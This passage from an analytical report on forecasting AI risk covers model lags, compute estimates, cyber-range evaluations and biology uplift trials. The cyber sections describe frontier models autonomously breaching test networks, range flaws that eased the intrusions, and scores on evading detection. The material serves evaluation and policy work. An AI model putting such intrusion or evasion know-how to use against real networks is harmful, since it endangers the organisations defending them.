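Kimi K3's lag therefore depends on which date a forecaster cares about. Open-weight models have reached the date of demonstration for this kind of attack, since one has completed it once, but they are much less reliable at it than closed models. All of these runs were on a deliberately vulnerable network that nobody was defending.

The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber is longer than AISI's result on short tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of cyber tests and found that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Because the two estimates use different tests and scales, the difference only weakly suggests that the gap has started to widen again.

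### American and Chinese models

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total computing capacity. The United States has kept that advantage, but Chinese models did not catch up. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American models. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the top of its general index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people in Washington keep announcing that China is catching up because they mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative.

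Some of the confusion comes from relying on developers' own results. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, whereas CAISI, which committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public set of difficult science questions (90 percent to 91) but trailed it on a software test that CAISI keeps private (44 to 60). Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks. If so, most published estimates of the lag are too short.

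The lag also depends on how followers catch up. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with less computing power to keep pace. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or use their models, for instance to generate training data. Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). China rejects the accusation. If the chairs are right, many Chinese gains can come only after an American release, which sets a minimum lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hard exploits than on general tests.

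Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented American chips and American developers have made distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is also a forecast, since nobody has yet measured a lag that long in the newest models.

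| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general | About 8 months |
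| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general | 7 months on average; 4 to 14 |

### How many copies a rival can run

Test scores don't measure how much computing power a country has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In November it put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips could together perform as many operations per second as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

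Epoch worked this out largely from satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that analysts measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the electrical power and then the number of chips. They estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which are already running. That figure can be checked against the site's substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230. The images allow a reasonably good estimate of power, but the number of chips also depends on assumptions about what Huawei has sold and installed.

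Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about a tenth of Colossus 2, though it may triple by the autumn of 2027. Satellite images also don't show the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates this at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute estimates China's total at 4.6 million, including smuggled chips, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. It also finds that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training AI, while Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

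A country can be so close on one measure and so far behind on the other because a test needs only one copy of a model, running on a few machines for a few hours. Copying and distillation save on training as well. But every copy that a state puts to work needs its own share of computing power. If total capacity is C, each attempt at a task uses c, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then the number of successes is

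successes = (C / c) × p

Suppose a rival has a sixteenth of the leader's computing capacity, and its model succeeds in one attack attempt in ten, while the leader's succeeds in seven in ten. If each attempt uses the same amount of computing, the leader completes 112 times as many attacks. If the rival's model needs only a tenth of the computing per attempt, the ratio falls to about 11. The low prices of Chinese models suggest that they do save some computing, although advertised prices are a poor guide to computing used.

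The number of agents a state can run matters most for work that can be divided among them, such as searching all of an opponent's software for flaws or running thousands of research projects. It matters much less for a single intrusion, so a ransomware gang doesn't need a data centre. DeepSeek seems to be short of capacity for both training and running models. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plan to train models on those chips.

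### Models that outsiders cannot see

Published lags are measured from a model's public release, but the company has had the model for longer. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for internal use. These are far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the report. Most of the detail comes from anonymous insiders, but there is firmer evidence that such models exist. In August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In November one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,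 a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

Suppose a company develops a capability in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in October. Outsiders measure a lag of six months, but the true lag is nine. If the company instead waits until July to release it and the open model still arrives in October, the measured lag drops to three months. Open models then appear to be catching up quickly, even though the true lag is still nine months.

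Forecasts based on public data put the first demonstration of a capability too late, because they leave out the time a model spends inside the company before release. The same omission makes the measured lag between the first demonstration and wide availability too short by the same amount, so a forecast of when everyone will have the capability can still be right. The two errors cancel only while companies hold models back for about as long as they used to. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap between the US and China could be longer or shorter than the gap between their public models.

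### Adding a lag to an arrival date

Forecasters can estimate when an open-weight model will have a capability by adding a lag to the date they expect a closed model to have it. In April 2026, for example, the best closed models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert two hours, with 80 percent success. They would reach 40-hour tasks at the same success rate in December 2027 if this time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and in February 2029 if it doubles every eight. In the longest record of lags, Epoch AI's for Chinese models, the lag ranges from four to 14 months and averages seven.

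| Closed model arrives | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | April 2028 | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| February 2029 | June 2029 | September 2029 | April 2030 |

The dates span 24 months, 14 from uncertainty about the doubling time and ten from uncertainty about the lag, so a better estimate of the lag would help nearly as much as a better estimate of the doubling time. The earliest date assumes a fast arrival and a short lag, and the latest assumes a slow arrival and a long lag. If a sudden jump in capability takes longer to copy, early arrivals will have long lags, and the plausible dates will cluster in the first half of 2029.

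The same calculation can be checked against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from the public. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), so the lag between the two American companies was very short. By AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos between early August and early November. Kimi K3 was well below that level in July, and in December 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* still predicted that a Chinese model would match it within months. The range of 4 to 7 months was therefore probably too short, while the range of 4 to 14 months runs until June 2027.

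AISI had warned that its study, which compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag is roughly the capability gap divided by the follower's rate of progress. Epoch's average gap of eight index points and its stricter lag estimate of six months imply that followers gain about 1.3 points a month. If a leader jumps ahead by four extra points and the follower keeps the same pace, the lag grows by three months.

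The speed at which rivals catch up can also change. Competitors cannot distil a model without access to it, so restricted releases may lengthen the lag for the capabilities that most worry governments. Earlier access to new chips could shorten it. According to ServerNews, Huawei says a new chip for training AI will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. A rival that stole a model's weights would have almost no lag.

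## Controlled tests of what AI lets people do

Time horizons and lags describe models, but a threat also depends on what people can do with them. Testers can study this by letting a model attempt a whole hostile operation by itself, or by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Cyber testers mostly let the model attempt the operation, because software can carry out every step. Uplift matters more in biology, because somebody has to handle the cells.

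High scores on separate puzzles are not enough to support either kind of claim. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Uplift has no comparably firm definition. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting from an explicit threat model, which specifies who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have. The type of attacker matters because a model that doubles a novice's chances of success may not help a state laboratory at all.

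### Attacks on undefended networks

AISI's best-known tests use two cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, a model has to steal data from a protected database inside a company. McFadyen and colleagues group its 32 steps, which include stealing passwords and moving between machines, into nine milestones. The other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing the models used added roughly the same number of steps to their progress, with no sign of a plateau.

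None of those models finished The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first to do so in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

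Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Six successes are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate from 26 to 88 percent. If two versions of a model were equally good, there would still be a more than one-in-three chance of a gap at least as large as the one between three successes and six. The later checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished a range that the earlier one had failed to finish, but these numbers don't show by how much.

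Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. The models began with network access, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The networks had deliberate weaknesses, no security software and no defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that it was unknown whether it could succeed against well-defended ones.

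### Adding defences

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, partly addresses that. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, protected internal traffic and security software on the machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting without any login credentials for them.

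AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in some news reports is probably GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both models ran experiments and built their own tools when known techniques failed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

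An error in the router's settings made the test easier than AISI intended, because models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets because it worked badly in the simulation, and this may have helped models trying to obtain an administrator's credential. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that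 the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

These models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, so they can very likely break into this network reliably. The result is much weaker evidence of what share of other networks they could break into, because it comes from a single network. That network is also unusual, since most organisations now rely on cloud services that Zero Energy lacks. A forecaster would learn more from one run on each of 20 different networks than from 20 runs on the same one.

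Live defenders can greatly reduce attackers' success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers on the same networks with and without AI defenders. Across the scenarios, the attackers' success ranged from 41 to 100 percent without defenders and from 0 to 55 percent with them. On a six-machine network and a 30-machine network, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of targets captured from 100 percent to zero. On a more complex company network, the attackers still got through, but they advanced three times more slowly and captured 45 percent fewer machines.

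These experiments gave the defenders generous conditions. In one setup a single agent had full control of every machine on the network, and in some tests the attacker had only an hour. The frontier model was Opus 4.6, which gets only halfway through The Last Ones on average, so the results don't show that AI defenders would stop GPT-6.2 Astra. One defending agent, a smaller model, noticed the intruder on the company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but then locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defence. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges.

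Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a better reason to expect that attackers will have trouble on watched networks. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested models on current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" group, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. On tasks that tested evasion of detection, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. Evasion is the skill that matters most against live defenders, and it hardly changed between these models, even though GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did. However, there were few evasion tasks, and the comparison covers only one step between model generations.

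People working with a model may do better than the model alone, but AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy. In a separate exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for errors in a test copy of their own cloud platform. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. No comparable team searched without AI, so it is unclear how much the models contributed.

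### Three tests of help with biology

Biologists have tested models' knowledge, how much models help novices at a computer, and how much models help novices in a laboratory. The results of these tests seem to contradict each other.

The knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio helped create. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The final test has the 322 questions that passed expert review and that non-experts could not answer by searching the web. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent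 of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned the consensus of the whole field, while any one expert knows only part of it. The test covers advice about standard methods, most of which have ordinary medical uses, and its scores don't measure how dangerous a model is.

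Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much AI models help novices with biology questions and computer-based tasks. They used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, each worked under just one of these conditions. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them.

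On one long virology task, however, participants scored no better with AI (53 percent) than without it (58 percent). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. This suggests that part of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping people find information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble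 the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

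The AI group did better on other measures in the same trial. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

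Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their model's estimate for the core tasks alone is a 1.32-fold increase, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to 8.7 percent. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase that small. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore rules out a dramatic gain in what novices could do in the summer of 2025, but not a modest one.

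| Study | Comparison | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | o3 alone and virologists | 322 questions | 43.8% and 22.1% correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices at a computer, with and without AI | 57 people | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times higher with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI | 153 people | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

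### Why all three can be right

Differences in the models used can't explain much of the contrast, since o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were available in both studies of novices. The studies differed more in their tasks and participants.

Part of the gap comes from elicitation, meaning how much of a model's ability its user draws out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, which is above the experts' score but well below the 43.8 percent that o3 scored alone. The comparison is rough because the novices used several models and may have answered a different mix of questions. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and heavy users were no more successful at cell culture than light users. As the weeks passed, the people with AI became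 less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Expertise matters for the same reason. Experts wrote the knowledge-test questions in technical language that already contains much of the diagnosis. A novice whose experiment fails has to work out what to ask and then notice if the answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants using AI were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were completely certain. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, and a small group with one such member may be a more realistic threat than a group of beginners. None of the three studies tested trained biologists using AI in a laboratory.

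The most common explanation is tacit skill, which people pick up by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with this explanation. The results for the separate tasks fit it less well. Experts expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. But more than half the novices managed it without AI, and AI helped more with it than with any other task. On the DNA task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix these gaps in knowledge even if the novices' practical skills didn't improve.

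Such errors were still common a year later. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test published in August, consists of 149 changes that scientists made to published laboratory procedures during real work. A model has to make each change and adjust every later step the change affects. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the eight other models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. Models with these scores could still give a good deal of wrong advice, but nobody has shown how a higher score on this test would change results in a laboratory.

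### When the models are already out of date

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only six weeks into the eight-week trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The six-month delay before publication is short for a trial of this type. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Across all the studies it examined, the average time from model release to publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026.

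This distorts comparisons between fields. The cyber results above come from models released in 2026, and the laboratory result comes from models about a year older. A minister who compares them may conclude that AI is dangerous in cyber and harmless in biology, even though some of the difference comes from the age of the models.

Some findings from an old trial stay useful. The success rates of the people without AI show how hard the tasks are for beginners, and a new model doesn't change that. The record of where people got stuck indicates which improvements would matter, such as reliable DNA sequences. The estimated uplift is probably close to a minimum for newer models without safeguards, given the same kind of user and assuming the models haven't got worse at anything relevant. The upper limit of 2.6 goes out of date first, because it applies only to what the tested models could do. Hong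 and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that findings may not transfer to other tasks or to users with less experience of AI, and novices' experience is changing too.

Repeating the trial with the same tasks could show how uplift changes over time, but how well it does so depends heavily on the design. Suppose investigators repeat the cell culture task with new models and the same numbers of people, and 55 percent again succeed without AI. If they compare the ratio in the new trial with the ratio in the old one, about 95 percent of the people with AI would need to succeed to show that uplift had risen since 2025. The threshold is this high because each ratio carries the uncertainty of its own control group and the task leaves little room for improvement.

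They could instead randomly assign people to an old model or a new one within a single trial. If 69 percent succeeded with the old model, as in 2025, then 83 percent with the new one would be enough to show a difference. Testing both models in the same trial also removes the effect of people getting better at using AI. The old model must still be available, so an open-weight model would make a good permanent reference. Counting the steps each person completes, as well as who finishes, would provide more information from the same number of people.

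Cyber tests are much easier to repeat, since a new model can attempt an old range within days. But a range can go from impossible to easy between two models, as Zero Energy did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster can then date the change to within one generation but has no rate of progress to extrapolate. According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version, and to start models both outside and inside the network. Separate scores for getting in and for moving around once inside would show which is holding the models back.

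## What experts and security practitioners expect

Tests can measure how well a model answers virology questions or how far it gets into a simulated network, but not how much more likely an epidemic or a damaging attack becomes as a result. That also depends on how many people want to cause one, what else stands in their way and how defenders respond. Nobody can measure this risk by experiment, so governments ask people who know the subject to estimate it. Some parts of their answers have held up much better than others.

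### When a capability comes and what it would do

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists, most of them invited for their record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026.

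The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent for the year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described earlier. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

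The experts' date was therefore about five years too late. The date depends on how fast a few companies improve their models, and biologists have no special insight into that. The experts' estimate of the effect could still be sound, because it depends on what has kept people from making pathogens so far, which is much closer to what they study.

The two judgements combine in a simple formula. If E is the epidemic and C is the capability,

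P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(E given no C)

Suppose a forecaster gives C an 8 percent chance of arriving by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5 percent if C arrives and 0.2 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then about 0.3 percent. Once C arrives, a forecaster who stands by those two risk estimates has to raise the overall risk to 1.5 percent. The mistake about the date doesn't affect the 1.5 percent estimate.

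The 1.5 percent partly reflects what forecasters infer from the assumed date. Being told to assume such an early arrival also tells them that AI is moving faster than expected, and they will probably raise the risk for that reason as well as for the capability itself. A more serious problem is that someone who thinks no model will match top virologists before 2030 probably imagines that the first one to do so will be very good at practical laboratory help. If o3 reached the threshold without being that good, the experts were wrong about what the test measures, and that error does affect the 1.5 percent.

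Conditional estimates also let a government compare countermeasures before it knows when a capability will arrive. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4 percent if companies also secured their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The model safeguards included keeping frontier models' weights closed, which is hard to rely on when open-weight models follow within months.

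None of these percentages can be checked soon, because if the true risk in 2028 is 1.5 percent, there is still a 98.5 percent chance that no such epidemic occurs that year.

### Predicting the result of a trial

In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices before they came out. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of novices would complete all the core tasks with the internet alone, and what share would do so with AI as well.

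| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, the virologists were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. With groups this small, no difference between them was statistically significant at the usual threshold. But when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the resamples. Every group overestimated the novices. Even the superforecasters' 16 percent was well off, since a true rate of 16 percent would produce four or fewer successes among the 77 people with AI only about 1 time in 300.

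The ranking is different for uplift, which matters more for policy. The ratios in the table, calculated from the group medians, imply that virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists' ratio is closer to the trial's result, though the trial was too small to rule out either. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner but had a reasonable idea of how much a chatbot would help.

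Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

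The change is small given how surprising the result was, but it is defensible because the trial covered beginners working for eight weeks, and the outbreak could also come from trained attackers or a laboratory accident. Respondents cut their forecasts of what novices could do by much more. Their risk estimates also moved closer together, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

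These respondents estimated 0.3 percent after o3 had matched the top virologists, whereas the earlier experts' conditional estimate would suggest something nearer 1.5 percent. The two groups were made up of different people, and some of the later respondents may not have known about o3. Still, the low figure suggests that forecasters gave the test result less weight once it was real than when it was hypothetical.

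Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how their risk estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median risk estimate would be 0.7 percent. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. Respondents forecast lower success rates with AI than in either scenario, at 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

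The two studies found opposite errors. Forecasters expected models to match virologists on a test much later than the models did, but they overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. A planner therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that everything will come sooner than the experts say. That adjustment would have improved the forecast of when models would match virologists, but made the forecast of practical help worse.

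### A survey of security practitioners

Officials who buy and use AI systems may know things that biologists and forecasters don't. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

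Most respondents expect very capable AI within a decade. Sixty-three percent gave 2032 or earlier as their best guess for when "AGI-like" systems will arrive, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. The survey defined these systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that such systems will arrive by those dates.

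The findings on cyber conflict are closer to the present. They come from the 42 people who chose to answer that part of the survey.

- 82 percent thought existing AI agents could already match human experts on specific cyber tasks.
- 88 percent expected AI to make cyber defence significantly better or to transform it, yet 57 percent expected it to tilt the balance towards attackers.
- 90 percent rated AI that finds software flaws and turns them into weapons as a high or critical risk.
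- 70 percent put attacks that come faster than defenders can respond among their top three challenges, and 68 percent put the lower barrier for unskilled attackers there.

Attackers can have an advantage even while defence improves, if they improve sooner. In written comments, most respondents expected AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more widely rather than invent new kinds of attack. They expected this above all at poorly funded water, power and municipal services.

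Twenty-five people answered the survey's section on chemical and biological weapons. A third thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37 percent expected it to within two or three years. Few of the survey's questions match a planner's one-to-three-year horizon as closely, but this one doesn't put a number on "meaningfully". Someone who thinks the yearly risk of an epidemic has risen from 0.3 to 0.4 percent could choose the same answer as someone who thinks it has risen fivefold.

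When asked about AI in military operations, 62 percent of respondents said one of their top three concerns was that it would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. They saw the largest opportunities in cyber defence (73 percent) and intelligence analysis (61 percent). Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to lower the risk. But on how AI would reshape conflict in general, the largest group, 32 percent, was unsure.

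Respondents mostly blamed institutions rather than technology for holding the United States back. The gaps they named most often in defences against AI threats were speed of response (59 percent), laws and regulations (48 percent) and coordination with private companies (38 percent). Their comments on military adoption focused most on the shortage of staff who understand AI. Others mentioned data that cannot be transferred between systems, and roughly a quarter of the comments on obstacles mentioned slow procurement.

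This is probably the survey's best evidence, because practitioners have watched these institutions from inside, while they know little more than an informed outsider about when AGI will arrive. It concerns the gap between demonstrating a capability and using it, but gives no estimate of how long that gap will be. IST's label is debatable, since missing software, as well as a slow bureaucracy, can delay a response.

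IST invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, and did not try to represent the whole profession. All respondents were based in the United States, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey probably missed colleagues who think AI is unimportant. The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey, and in 2025 it also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so the survey is not fully independent of the biological studies.

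Small groups add sampling error. The 57 percent who expected attackers to gain were 24 of 42 people, and even if they had been sampled at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 71 percent. Seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10 percent chance of AGI than for a 50 percent chance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept the middle date and dropped the other two. Apparently a fair number of practitioners aren't used to expressing uncertainty this way. A larger problem for forecasting is that most of the questions had no deadline or test, so nobody will be able to score the answers.

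### A panel that answers again and again

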